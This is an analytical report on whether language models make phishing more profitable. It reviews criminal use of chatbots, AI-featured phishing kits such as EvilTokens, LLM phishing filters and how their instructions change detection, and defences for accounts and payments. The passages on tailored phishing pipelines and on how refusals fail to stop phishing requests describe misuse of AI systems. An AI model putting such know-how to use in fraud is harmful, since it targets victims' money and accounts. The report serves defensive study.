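Software can collect passwords unattended, and an attacker can sell them to avoid the later work. Oest and colleagues found that the credentials of 64 percent of the defrauded customers in their study later appeared in a public dump, usually after the first fraudulent transaction. But sellers may not earn much. Heiding and colleagues suggest that low-value credential theft might bring in as little as $10. Even if 10 percent of recipients clicked and 7.42 percent of those clicks produced a password that sold for $10, each message would earn only 7.4 cents, less than the 8.75 cents it costs with human checking.

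### Where defences would reduce profit most

Revenue per message is the payoff times the click rate times the conversion rate, so halving any one of them has the same effect. Starting from a 10 percent click rate, that cuts the profit per message from 23 cents to about 7, while doubling the attacker's running costs cuts it only to about 14. In this example, stopping half of the stolen passwords from leading to a theft would therefore reduce profit more than making models or email delivery more expensive.

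Another advantage of defences that work after the click is that they don't depend on anyone recognising the email as fake. A bank can delay a suspicious transfer however convincing the email was. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, thieves took an average of 5.19 days, which gives banks some time to act, although the fastest took less than an hour.

Oest and colleagues also measured how browser warnings affected conversion. Two hours after security companies first detected a fake website, visitors were less than half as likely to have their account compromised as just before detection. But 63 percent of the visits that led to a compromised account happened before detection.

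The profit model doesn't cover attackers who want information or disruption rather than money. Heiding and colleagues cite the 2016 phishing attack on John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, as an example. One successful message may justify a lot of human work for such attackers, and making stolen money harder to move wouldn't deter them.

### Which later steps software can do

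Language models can already help build the phishing website. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* compares how well coding agents, models that write and run software by themselves, can copy an existing site. Of the 37 agents, 9 produced all five of the pages the researchers looked for, and 16 produced none that worked. Each attempt took 15 minutes or less, and those with a recorded price cost under $2. The researchers scored visual similarity only relative to the best and worst copies, so the results don't establish whether the sites would fool anyone. Newer agents would probably fail less often.

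The saving may be small for an attacker who wants to imitate a well-known bank. By 2019, phishing kits already let people without technical skills set up convincing fake websites, and Oest and colleagues describe one kit that translated its pages into 14 languages, depending on the visitor. Models could make more difference to attackers who imitate small organisations. No seller would have built a kit for a village choir's ticket page, but an agent might copy the page for a dollar or two. That would also reduce the mismatch between a tailored message and a generic website.

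Automating the conversation with the victim would be far more valuable. SecurityWeek reports that the costliest crimes in the FBI's 2025 figures were investment fraud at over $8.6 billion, business email compromise at $3 billion and technical support scams at $2.1 billion. Together they made up about two thirds of all reported losses, about 64 times the losses from phishing. In these frauds, the criminal usually has to persuade the victim over several messages or calls. Losses in business email compromise average more than $120,000, so a criminal can spend many hours on each victim and still make a large profit.

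Hughes and colleagues saw a need for human review in such conversations. That need has probably fallen as models have improved at long tasks, but none of the experiments on tailored email measured how often a model working alone could get someone to pay.

Software seems to help least with moving the money. Someone has to control an account that can receive it, and Herley's argument about the shortage of money mules still applies even if a model has done everything up to that point. A model could write to potential mules or keep records of transfers, but it can't create a bank account that will pass the bank's checks just by writing better text.

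### What data would settle the conversion rate

Heiding and colleagues say they want to measure what happens after people click the link. A phishing experiment could go further than theirs by recording whether visitors try to submit a password, without storing what they type. Such an experiment would need to be large. The automatically tailored emails at TU Braunschweig drew 330 clicks, which at a 2.35 percent conversion rate would produce about eight successful frauds. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that tailoring raised the conversion rate by half, researchers would need about 3,200 clicks in each group, which would take more than 30,000 tailored emails.

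An experiment still couldn't track stolen money, so the most useful data would have to come from banks and payment companies. *Sunrise to Sunset* already has most of the right design because it links visits to fake websites with later fraud on the same accounts. A new version would also record how much thieves tried to take, how much they got and how much the bank recovered. It would compare customers who visited a fake page with similar customers who didn't, to subtract fraud with other causes.

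The researchers would also need the emails that led to the visits, so they could tell tailored phishing from generic phishing. Oest and colleagues matched 21,244 reported emails to fake websites and used them to work out when attackers sent their messages. With the text of such emails, researchers could check which ones contained accurate details about their recipients and whether those recipients lost more money.

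## What criminals are seen doing with language models

Most evidence about what criminals do with language models comes from security companies, which see attacks on their customers, and from AI companies, which see how people use their own models. These observers disagree, sometimes within one company. On 11 November 2026, Selena Larson, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, dismissed the idea that AI would make attackers "better, faster and stronger" as "marketing nonsense" (Coker, *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*, 2026). The next day, her colleague Daniel Blackford told reporters that AI use had spread across "the vast majority of the landscape" within six to eight months (Poireault, *Phishing Rises Three Times Faster in Europe Than Globally*, 2026).

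Both could be right, because most attackers could be using a tool that does little for them. Much of the confusion comes from treating three separate claims as one:

1. Criminals use language models for phishing.
2. They use them to tailor each message to one person.
3. Victims have lost more money as a result.

There is strong evidence that criminals use language models. There is some evidence that they use them to tailor messages, though it rarely shows how personal the messages were. Almost no evidence connects either the use or the tailoring to losses.

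### Accounts that AI companies have closed

AI companies have the most direct evidence of use because they can see what customers type. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. OpenAI banned it and related accounts. Their activity overlapped with that of groups security companies already tracked, and seemed to serve Chinese intelligence interests. A shared address is much better evidence that a phisher used a language model than a fluent email is, but investigators can find it only when an attacker reuses an address.

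Ordinary fraudsters use the models too. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation, translation and contact with victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another network, in Cambodia, that posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia. It used both an automated chatbot and people who typed requests into ChatGPT by hand, which OpenAI considered unusual. Anthropic (2025) also lists a romance-scam bot among its cases. Criminals have therefore begun to automate the long conversations that make many frauds expensive.

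Other gangs still rely on staff. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes a fake investment platform that cost one British victim hundreds of thousands of pounds. The fraudsters advertised it as powered by AI, but a different person working from a script seems to have played each friendly investor in the group chats.

Overall, OpenAI concluded in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that criminals were adding models to their existing routines rather than building new routines around the models. That is more consistent with a fraudster asking a chatbot to correct an email than with one running an automated pipeline to generate emails.

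Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists scams and fraud among seven areas of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The law firm Mishcon de Reya analysed an earlier set of 832 accounts in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. Of these accounts, 67.3 percent had used AI to write malware, while use for phishing messages had fallen by 8.6 percent. The firm takes this as a sign that criminals have moved on to more important uses.

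There are at least two other explanations. Phishers may have moved to open-weight models or to cheaper models from other companies, where Anthropic can't see them. A request for malware also looks more suspicious than a request for a polite note about an invoice, so the accounts Anthropic catches may underrepresent phishers.

### What kit sellers advertise

Criminals can buy phishing kits with AI features instead of building their own. The best-documented is EvilTokens, a service sold on Telegram for about $1,500 plus a $500 maintenance fee, according to the security company Huntress. The sellers promise messages tailored to the victim and help finding valuable financial targets. The service is intended for people who lack the skills to run such an operation themselves.

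Huntress' *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing* gives two figures that journalists have often repeated. Device-code phishing, the type of attack EvilTokens carries out, rose by 1,380 percent between the second half of 2025 and the first four months of 2026. In one 16-day wave in March that hit 344 organisations across five countries, no two messages were identical.

In device-code phishing, the victim unknowingly approves the attacker's sign-in on a genuine Microsoft page. The 1,380 percent figure covers all such attacks that Huntress saw, whether a person or a model wrote the message, but the headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *'Organised crime operating like a tech startup'*, describes it as a rise in "AI-enabled attacks". The later period was also shorter, so if the figure compares totals, attacks per month rose about 22-fold, not 15-fold. Without the starting number, we can't tell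 whether the total went from 10 to 148 or from 1,000 to 14,800.

The rise seems real, since *EvilTokens*, from a second security company, mnemonic, also describes a significant increase in 2026. But it notes that the technique has been around for years. A kit that made the technique easy to use could have caused a surge even if people wrote the messages themselves.

Phishing kits were already operating at a large scale. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) describes Tycoon2FA, a subscription service that produced tens of millions of phishing emails a month. At its peak, it accounted for about 62 percent of the phishing attempts Microsoft blocked. Microsoft attributes Tycoon2FA's power partly to specialisation, with separate criminal services supplying the templates, sending the emails and making money from the stolen accounts.

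Other kits have AI features, but there is less evidence that customers use them:

- **TheMailer** costs $6,000, runs on the buyer's own server and connects to six chatbots, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams*. An earlier kit, SpamGPT, cost $5,000 when Varonis described it in 2025.
- **Athena StealthRoute** includes an "AI Studio" where customers can request messages for different pretexts and audiences, as Maundrill (2026) reports in *New PhaaS Platform Uses AI to Craft Phishing Lures*. The security company Abnormal AI found about 89,700 messages linked to the kit at some 2,280 organisations in the six months to 9 October 2026.
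- **Bluekit** offers more than 40 imitation websites and an AI assistant. Varonis obtained access and gave the assistant a detailed brief for an attack on a single executive. It returned an outline full of placeholders that a person would have had to complete.

The Athena StealthRoute figure is an average of about 39 messages per organisation over half a year. Abnormal AI identified the messages by their links, so the count includes any that customers wrote themselves or bought ready-made from the kit's marketplace, and nobody outside the service knows how many came from the AI Studio.

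Bluekit shows how easily an advertisement can be mistaken for evidence of use. At the end of April 2026, Varonis described it as still in development and expected it to appear in future campaigns. Twelve days later, Huntress named it among kits operating at a similar level of sophistication to EvilTokens. Bluekit may have improved in that time, but Varonis provides the better evidence about its AI assistant because its researchers tested it. They could test it only with the default open-weight model, though, and the commercial models Bluekit listed might have done better.

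Asking prices are also weak evidence of demand. A seller may add a chatbot because rivals have one, and Sophos thinks criminals mention well-known models in their advertisements partly to make a product look modern. Still, if any of these kits tailors messages as well as its seller claims, buying it would cost far less than building a pipeline.

### The surge of December 2025

The most striking estimate of how many phishing emails involve AI comes from Hoxhunt, a company that trains employees to recognise phishing. For its *Phishing Trends Report*, Baker and Cartier (2026) examined samples of emails that got past filters and that employees then reported. They found signs of AI in 4 percent of the November 2025 sample, 56 percent of December's and 40 percent of January's.

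The signs were mostly visual. Emails counted as probably AI-assisted if they had features such as polished grammar, emojis beside the instructions, rounded buttons, coloured boxes or tidy labels in the page's code. Language models often produce these features, but so do people who copy a modern template. If the method wrongly flagged 5 percent of emails made by hand, it would report an AI share of 5 percent in a month when none were AI-assisted, which is more than it found in November. An error of that size can't explain the 56 percent it found in December, so something about the emails must have changed.

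The method can also miss AI use. A plain two-line message from a supposed colleague has no buttons or boxes, and nothing in it shows whether a model wrote it. Investigators also can't tell from the email whether the attacker used a model to research the recipient. The true share could be higher or lower than the estimate.

December's jump may also have come from a few large campaigns or popular kits switching to model-made templates, which would quickly raise the share of AI emails even if most criminals had changed nothing. The exact size of the jump is less certain because the November sample was smaller than the other two, although November's 4 percent was in line with the upper end of earlier months.

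There is little evidence that phishing as a whole surged at the same time. APWG counted 14,980 different email campaigns in November and 14,091 in December, a fall of 6 percent, while phishing sites rose by less than 3 percent. APWG and Hoxhunt receive reports from different people, so their figures needn't move together. But the two sets of figures fit better with criminals replacing old templates with new ones than with AI producing a large amount of additional phishing.

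An email template designed by a model is still generic phishing if an attacker sends the same message to a million people, though the fixed cost is lower. Baker and Cartier list generic templates as the most common sign of AI assistance, and they say the December campaigns were not individualised spear phishing on a large scale. Yet Sivesind (2026), in *'Cloudy with a Chance of Skynet' Defines 2025 Email Security*, a news article about the same findings, calls the attacks "highly personalized".

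### Worse messages, more of them

Proofpoint has the strongest examples of AI lowering the quality of phishing. Larson described a group the company calls TA4903, which used to send sophisticated messages impersonating US government bodies. After the group adopted AI, the text of its emails often failed to match the subject line or the attachment, and sometimes the emails had no text at all. Its fake websites became simpler and began to resemble one another. Proofpoint's *2026: The Year of AI Slop* (2026), published on 4 December, likewise contrasts warnings that AI improves phishing with a reality that is "much sloppier".

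Larson also thinks flawless grammar can count against a message, because real people make mistakes. That may be true of a note from a colleague, but there was no sign in the experiments on tailored emails that fluent writing deterred people.

A group can send bad emails and still make money. An attacker who sends huge numbers of messages can't have a person check each one, so some will go out blank. If AI lets a group send ten times as many emails and each is half as likely to succeed, the group still gets five times as many victims. Larson accepts that AI has made campaigns faster and easier to scale. TA4903's earnings before and after the change would matter more than how its emails looked, but outsiders don't know those figures.

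Sophos takes a position between these extremes. Its report, based on investigations and data from more than 625,000 customer organisations, concludes that AI has made familiar attacks faster and more fluent in many languages but has created few new attacks. It describes AI-assisted deception as "operational" rather than experimental. Much of its evidence for this comes from criminal advertisements for products such as automated voice callers and invented dating profiles, though some of these have favourable reviews from buyers. One recruiter who had earlier looked for call-centre staff for phishing was trying to hire a specialist in writing instructions for AI models. Other forum members dismissed AI or worried that it would take their work.

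### Why the counts disagree

The published figures measure different things, and only some of them measure AI use at all:

| Source | Figure | What it counts | How AI use is identified |
|---|---:|---|---|
| FBI | 0.4% | Phishing complaints in 2025 | Marked as related to AI |
| Baker and Cartier | 56% | Sample of reported emails, December 2025 | Appearance and code |
| Huntress | +1,380% | Device-code phishing attacks | Not identified |
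| Maundrill | 89,700 | Messages linked to one kit | Not identified |
| Mishcon de Reya | 832 | Accounts in one AI company's data | The company's own records |

The FBI's share and Hoxhunt's differ by a factor of more than 100, but both could be right. Someone who has lost money to a fake bank message has no reason to inspect its code, and most of the emails in Hoxhunt's sample never led to a complaint.

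How investigators find their cases also affects what they conclude. A blank email or a mismatched attachment makes AI use obvious, while a convincing email gives no hint of it, so the attacks that Larson can identify as AI-assisted probably include too many failures. Huntress has the opposite problem, because its analysts noticed EvilTokens through the organisations that the wave had affected, and people who spotted and deleted the message would have left little trace in that data. Those 344 organisations are also few compared with the more than 60,000 customer environments in which Huntress then blocked the attack.

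Sophos concludes that AI-assisted attacks are probably more common than any security company can prove. In its clearest case, which involved malware rather than phishing, investigators could tell how the attacker used AI only because they could examine a device that still held the attacker's development tools. Phishing emails rarely contain comparable evidence.

The companies reporting these findings also have commercial interests in them. Hoxhunt, which sells training, concludes that good training works, and Huntress, which sells protection for accounts, concludes that defending accounts now matters more than defending the inbox. *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how Proofpoint promoted its own detection method in October 2026 as an answer to AI-written phishing. These interests don't make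 the observations false, but they affect which findings a company puts in a headline. Larson's criticism is somewhat more credible because a company that sells protection usually gains little by playing down a threat, although doing so may reassure customers that the products they already have are enough.

AI companies have reasons to show that they catch criminals and that their products do more good than harm. OpenAI says people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as criminals use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. The comparison depends on OpenAI recognising the criminal uses. It is also a poor measure of harm, because one request can produce a template that is sent to thousands of people, while a person checking a suspicious message usually protects only themselves.

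### How personal the messages are

The EvilTokens campaign is the best evidence of tailoring. Its messages included construction bids, documents to sign and Microsoft forms, with real company names and a context that suited the recipient's work. Huntress says AI generated them to match each victim's role, and the sellers mention AI tailoring in their announcements.

Ordinary mail-merge software can make every message different by inserting a name and a company, so the fact that no two messages were identical is weaker evidence of AI personalisation than Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) suggests. A construction bid that suits one builder also suits thousands of others. In Francia and colleagues' survey, the only kind of message that clearly gained from tailoring named a coworker and a shared project, which is more personal than a construction bid.

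Mail merge seems to be common. Baker and Cartier found that automatic personalisation was already fairly widespread but not very good, because emails sometimes arrived with the name of a blank field in place of the recipient's details. These errors didn't become less frequent during 2025. A language model that wrote each email from a profile would be unlikely to make them, so they suggest that software was filling in a template.

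APWG's figures don't show a burst of variety either. If criminals had begun to send a different email to every recipient in December, the number of distinct subject lines might have risen, but it fell. (It rose sharply in the second quarter of 2026, although the count has swung widely before.)

Huntress reports that after a successful attack, EvilTokens can read the victim's emails, calendar and documents and use them to write payment requests in the victim's style. Jamie Levy of Huntress estimates that this takes minutes instead of hours. Access to private messages and files would overcome a major weakness of the research pipelines, which depend on public information. Someone who got into the choir chairman's mailbox would know about the hall booking, the unpaid invoice and how he usually signs off, even if none of it was on the choir's website. But this tailoring needs a hijacked account,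 so it reaches the contacts of existing victims rather than everyone on a list.

Sophos also cites a broader claim from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, that attackers are moving away from generic phishing and using language models to build rapport with individuals through messages. In the same Mandiant data, only 6 percent of intrusions began with email phishing, while 11 percent began with phone-based phishing. Tailoring may therefore be growing mainly in conversations, which are harder to collect and compare than emails.

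Investigators could measure how personal the emails are by checking the facts in several hundred from one campaign. Names, employers and job titles can come from a purchased list. Correct details about a recipient's projects or colleagues, in sentences that vary between recipients, would be much better evidence of a pipeline that generates each email.

### Whether losses have risen because of it

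Reported US phishing losses were nearly five times as high in 2025 as in 2021, but the category may not cover the same crimes in both years. Even a real rise could have come from better phishing kits, a shift towards richer victims or more complete reporting. The kit Tycoon2FA, for example, grew during the same period, and its success may have had little to do with whether a person or a language model wrote the emails.

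Proofpoint's data show how hard it is to attribute growth in phishing to AI. Poireault reports that the company's phishing detections grew 1.5-fold worldwide between 2025 and 2026, 4.5-fold in Europe and sixfold in the UK. Better translation by language models might explain why detections grew faster in Europe than worldwide, but it can't explain why they grew even faster in the UK, where attackers can write in English. European users also clicked on 8.3 of every 100 malicious messages that reached them, compared with 2.0 worldwide. That difference is large enough to affect losses, but the figures don't separate messages written by models from the rest.

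Researchers could best measure the effect if police seized the servers of a phishing kit that had added an AI feature on a known date. The records might show which customers used the feature, how many messages they sent and how many accounts they captured. Researchers could then compare the success rates of customers who used the feature before and after it was added, and use customers who never adopted it to account for other trends. If banks matched the captured accounts to later thefts, researchers could also compare how much money was stolen.

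Measuring whether tailoring captures more accounts would require data from a large phishing kit. Suppose one untailored message in 1,000 leads to a captured account and tailoring raises that rate by half. Researchers would need about 78,000 tailored messages and as many untailored ones to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. All the Athena StealthRoute messages that Abnormal AI found in six months would be too few, but a service the size of Tycoon2FA would send enough in a day. Thefts are rarer than captured accounts, so measuring a change in losses would need even more messages.

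## Whether defences cancel the gain

Defenders can check every incoming message with the same language models that attackers use. They also control the accounts and payments that an attacker needs. An attacker earns nothing from a perfect message to the choir treasurer if her email provider recognises it as phishing, or if her bank holds the transfer until she confirms it by phone.

The earlier profit figures give a rough idea of how many messages a filter has to stop to make the attack unprofitable. If 10 percent of recipients click, clicks convert at the median rate and a successful fraud pays $136, a tailored message brings in 32 cents on average and costs 8.75 cents. A filter that stopped 73 percent of these messages would eliminate the profit. If a successful fraud paid $1,127, the filter would have to stop 97 percent.

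### What language models catch

Heiding and colleagues tested language models as filters as well as attackers. They showed the models 381 emails, asked how suspicious each was on a scale from 0 to 100, and counted a score of 50 or more as a detection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, caught 97.25 percent of the phishing emails and flagged none of the legitimate ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from the same year, caught only 15 percent of the 51 AI-generated emails that had gone to the volunteers in the click experiment. It also flagged 2 of the 18 legitimate emails.

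Claude caught every tailored email, whether software or a human expert had written it, but missed ten of the 53 conventional phishing emails in the test. If most filters worked like this, tailoring would make a phishing email less likely to reach the inbox. At TU Braunschweig, tailored emails drew about 1.5 times as many clicks as a model-written generic email among comparable people. That advantage would disappear if tailored emails were less than two thirds as likely as generic ones to reach the inbox.

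However, the researchers had generated 301 of the 363 phishing emails with AI for their own study, so the result mostly shows how well Claude recognises emails of that kind. Claude often gave the sender's address as a reason for suspicion, and the address has little to do with tailoring. The test also included only 18 legitimate emails, which is far too few to measure false alarms. A filter that wrongly flags 15 percent of legitimate mail would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting all 18 right.

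Filters already in use did much worse. The university's commercial spam filter and threat management system flagged 1 of the 3,949 attack emails that Czybik and colleagues tested it on. Ordinary spam filters also stopped none of the AI-generated emails that Heiding and colleagues sent to volunteers, although the filters blocked several older phishing examples in a pilot test.

Tailoring removes one of the clearest signs of a mass campaign, thousands of copies of the same text, but the messages may still share other features. Czybik and colleagues note that the sender names in their campaign could have been a reliable signal once someone had noticed the pattern. Such a signal would protect later recipients better than the first ones, and defenders would notice it sooner if people reported the emails they received. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, participants were less inclined to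 report the most heavily tailored emails.

### What screening costs

Heiding and colleagues estimate that a language model can screen 1,000 emails for $3.36 to $8.94, depending on the model. These are 2025 prices for newer models than the ones they tested. Screening an email costs less than a cent, while an attacker spends 3 to 5 cents on a tailored message, but the defender also has to screen legitimate mail. If one email in 1,000 is phishing, the defender spends $3.36 to $8.94 per phishing email.

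Whether this is worthwhile depends on what share of email is phishing. Heiding and colleagues put the break-even share between 0.69 and 2.56 percent at their lowest conversion rate, and between 0.05 and 0.19 percent at their highest. They cite an estimate that phishing makes up roughly 1 percent of all email.

Some of the break-even figures look too low. With a 54 percent click rate, a $136 loss per success and the lowest conversion rate, an average phishing email costs its recipient 44 cents. Phishing would then have to make up about 0.77 percent of emails for even a perfect filter to justify the price of GPT-5, and 2 percent to justify the price of Claude Opus. The published figures are 0.69 and 1.12 percent.

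Cheaper models have since made this less important. At GPT-6 Luna's list price, screening the same amount of text would cost about 18 cents per 1,000 emails. If the model caught nearly all phishing, it would pay for itself when about one email in 450 was phishing, even with a 10 percent click rate and the lowest conversion rate. But these calculations leave out the cost of false alarms, which can be much larger than the model fees.

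### False alarms in ordinary mail

Suppose a company receives a million messages, of which 0.1 percent are phishing, and its filter catches 97 percent of phishing and wrongly flags 1 percent of legitimate mail. The filter catches 970 of the 1,000 phishing messages but also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 legitimate ones. Fewer than one in eleven flagged messages is phishing.

If someone at the US average wage spent a minute checking each flagged message, the work would take 183 hours and cost about $6,300, or $6.50 for each phishing message caught. With a 10 percent click rate, the median conversion rate and a loss of $1,127 per successful attack, each phishing message caught would have caused an average loss of $2.65. Checking every flagged message would therefore cost more than the fraud it prevented, though a company that expected much larger losses might still find it worthwhile. Showing the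 recipient a warning is cheaper, but people may stop reading warnings that are wrong ten times out of eleven.

The result depends heavily on the share of messages that are phishing. If 1 percent of the million messages were phishing, the same filter would catch 9,700 and raise 9,900 false alarms, so about half of the flagged messages would be phishing. To match that proportion when only 0.1 percent are phishing, the filter would have to cut its false alarm rate to about 0.1 percent.

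This problem is often hard to see in published tests because so much of the test data is phishing. *JEV vs. LLMs* (2026) compares the detection system Jev with three language models, including Google's Gemini and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. All four caught 92 to 98 percent of the phishing emails, but only 65 to 71 percent of the emails they flagged were phishing. Jev did best on both measures. Its results imply that about half of the test emails were phishing and that it wrongly flagged about 38 percent of the legitimate ones. The paper recommends using such results to decide which emails to examine first, rather than to block them automatically.

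Filters for text messages have similar problems. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) sent spam and legitimate messages to phones running three filtering apps. The apps missed 8 to 27 percent of the spam and wrongly flagged 4 to 13 percent of the legitimate messages. Three online services, designed for email or general text, missed 17 to 85 percent of the spam. The service that missed the least spam also flagged 65 percent of the legitimate messages. All of the apps and services did worse when the researchers altered the spam.

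These tests covered all unwanted messages, including advertisements, and measured only how well the filters classified the text. Phone companies can also use information about the sender and the network. The researchers' own model did far better than the apps, missing about 1 percent of spam and wrongly flagging 0.3 percent of legitimate messages. It also caught 910 of 913 fraudulent texts from a separate, newer collection. Filters can therefore be better than the apps people can install, at least for the kinds of fraud in those collections.

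The next table compares several filters on the assumption that one message in 1,000 is unwanted. The GPT-4o mini figures come from a benchmark described below.

| Filter | Unwanted messages caught | Legitimate messages flagged | False alarms per message caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Assumed filter in the example | 97% | 1% | 10 |
| Jev (email) | 98% | about 38% | about 390 |
| GPT-4o mini, best instructions (email) | 93.7% | 3.8% | 41 |
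| Best app (text messages) | 92% | 4.1% | 44 |
| Researchers' own model (text messages) | 98.9% | 0.3% | 3 |

The detection rates are all above 90 percent, but the number of false alarms per message caught varies by a factor of more than 100. For a filter used on ordinary mail, the false alarm rate matters more than another percentage point or two of detection.

### Why the same model can succeed or fail

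How well a model filters phishing depends partly on how its operator sets it up. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) tested 11 models with 10 sets of standing instructions on 2,000 artificial emails, half of them phishing. The share of phishing that GPT-4o mini missed ranged from under 1 percent when it was told to put security first to 97 percent when it was told to be efficient. GPT-4o's poor result in Heiding and colleagues' test may therefore be due as much to the question they asked as to the model.

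The best instructions produced the 93.7 percent detection rate in the table, but their false alarm rate rose sharply on kinds of legitimate email that were rare in the main test. Instructions that focused on particular warning signs made some capable models worse, by up to 19 percentage points, apparently because the models no longer used other evidence. When attackers adapted to the sign that a filter relied on, detection fell by up to half. After penalising high false alarm rates, Litvak considered only 4 of the 110 combinations of model and instructions attractive for practical use.

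Older detectors may have trouble because honest people use language models too. In *SoK*, Chen, Wu and colleagues tested five phishing detectors from academic research and five from industry. Nine of the ten scored lower on AI-generated messages than on human-written ones. The detector that did best on human-written phishing scored 0.78 on those messages and 0.53 on AI-generated ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

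In the human-written messages, phishing used more persuasive techniques, such as appeals to authority, than legitimate mail did. This difference mostly disappeared in the AI-generated messages, because the legitimate ones were also full of persuasive language. The human-written and AI-generated messages came from different collections, which may explain part of the change. But polished, persuasive writing is likely to become a weaker sign of fraud as more people let models draft their email.

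A filter could instead compare each message with the recipient's previous mail. *User-Centric Phishing Detection* (2026) proposes this as a way to reduce false alarms. Its system gives a language model the new message, a few legitimate emails retrieved from the recipient's past mail, and current information about the reputation of any links. For the choir treasurer, the filter might detect that questions about the hall have always come from one address and that this one came from another. An attacker's pipeline that relies on public web pages lacks that history, so the defender could tailor with better information, though this requires letting software read the recipient's mail.

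### Whether training helps

Companies often train their staff to resist phishing, but the largest controlled studies have found little benefit. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, followed more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health through ten simulated campaigns over eight months in 2023. It found no relationship between how recently employees had completed their annual security course and how likely they were to click a phishing link.

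The study also tested embedded training, in which anyone who clicks on a simulated phishing link immediately sees a lesson. The health system randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group that saw only an error page. Embedded training reduced the average failure rate by just 2 percent. The choice of pretext mattered far more: some messages fooled 1 or 2 percent of recipients, and others fooled 30 percent or more. A better pretext can therefore raise an attacker's success rate by more than this training lowers it.

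The training had a weak effect for two practical reasons. First, only about 10 percent of employees typically failed a given campaign, so the rest received no lesson from it, although more than half clicked on at least one link during the study. Second, over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. People who finished interactive lessons were 19 percent less likely to click on a later message, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

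Other large studies found no benefit. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month study of 14,000 employees in which embedded training seemed to make people slightly more likely to fail. The group that ran it found in a follow-up that people who received only a warning about the consequences of another failure did as well as people who received training. Litvak cites a study of 12,511 employees by Rozema and Davis, which found no statistically significant effect from either lectures or interactive exercises.

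Some evidence favours training. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports on a year of simulated phishing among more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies. Employees who failed a test and completed the follow-up training were 70 percent less likely to repeat the mistake. But many people who click on one message would avoid the next even without training, so this result is hard to interpret without an untrained group for comparison.

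*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises a field experiment with 355 university students and staff, in which mindfulness training worked better than additional lessons about rules, and better than no training. The training aims to make people stop and think about what a message asks them to do. This may suit tailored phishing better than a list of warning signs, because a well-written message with accurate details may not show any. But the experiment took place in 2017 or earlier, and none of these training studies used messages that a model had tailored to each recipient.

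### Protecting accounts and payments

Some recipients will click no matter what training they receive, so Czybik and colleagues recommend limiting the damage a click can do. They want organisations to require multi-factor authentication (proof of identity besides the password) for all critical services. They also recommend giving each account access only to what its owner needs, separating parts of the network and opening risky files in isolation.

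The strongest login methods, such as passkeys and physical security keys, check the website's address before they respond. If the treasurer lands on a convincing copy of her bank's site, her device detects the wrong address even if she doesn't notice it. This protection works equally well however carefully the message is tailored, so better writing doesn't help the attacker get past it.

Czybik and colleagues call technical controls the most reliable and scalable protection, but they didn't test these controls in their experiment. In the profit model, stronger login methods lower the conversion rate, and restricting what each account can do lowers the payoff.

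Login protection does little when a victim willingly makes the payment, as in business email compromise. Checking the request through a second channel can help. In Heiding and colleagues' tests, language models often gave good advice about suspicious emails, including to confirm the request another way. If the choir's treasurer must phone the chairman on a number she already has before paying a new account, an attacker who knows all about Saturday's concert still has to get past that call.

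### Removing personal information

Since pipelines depend on public information, people could try to publish less of it. Heiding and colleagues suggest sorting a person's public information by whether it is useful to that person and whether it is useful to an attacker. Details that help only the attacker are the obvious ones to remove. For example, a researcher may need a public list of publications to find collaborators but gain nothing from an old page listing their hobbies.

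Removing a few details may not help much, though. The pipeline at TU Braunschweig worked well even on people with short profiles, so it evidently needed only a few facts. It failed to personalise messages only for people it found nothing about.

Czybik and colleagues also note that universities and public bodies often have to publish names, roles and addresses. They recommend limiting unnecessary details, especially ones that software can link to an email address. The choir could list a shared treasurer's address without her name, and keep her personal address off the concert page. It would then be harder for a pipeline that started from her personal address to connect her to the choir, but anyone with a question about an invoice could still reach her.

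### What model providers can do

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but phishing is an unusually difficult case. AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, explains that phishing emails "are just regular emails". The harmful part is usually the website or attachment, which the model doesn't see. The same note asking the treasurer to check the invoice for Saturday's hall could come from the chairman or from a thief. To refuse every request that might be for phishing, a model would have to refuse to write emails at all.

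Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, in places such as email scanners and lists of malicious links. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to blanket statements and argues for placing some safeguards in the model and others elsewhere. That seems right for phishing. Refusing people who openly say they want to steal passwords would hardly affect honest users. But this stops only people who reveal their purpose, and existing refusals didn't prevent Heiding and colleagues from running their experiment.

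Open-weight models also limit what defences can do, because no company sees the requests. Czybik and colleagues assumed an attacker who ran such models privately to avoid being monitored, and even the small models they used wrote messages that people clicked on.

Monitoring accounts is more promising than judging single requests. The AI Snake Oil essay notes that investigators can consider hundreds of requests from one account, take their time, and use evidence from an actual attack to work out what the user intended. The risk of losing an account or facing prosecution may also deter some people. Mass tailoring should be easier to notice than occasional fraud, because a pipeline that writes to a million people must make at least a million requests. But volume alone doesn't prove fraud, because legitimate sales software may also research strangers and write to them individually.

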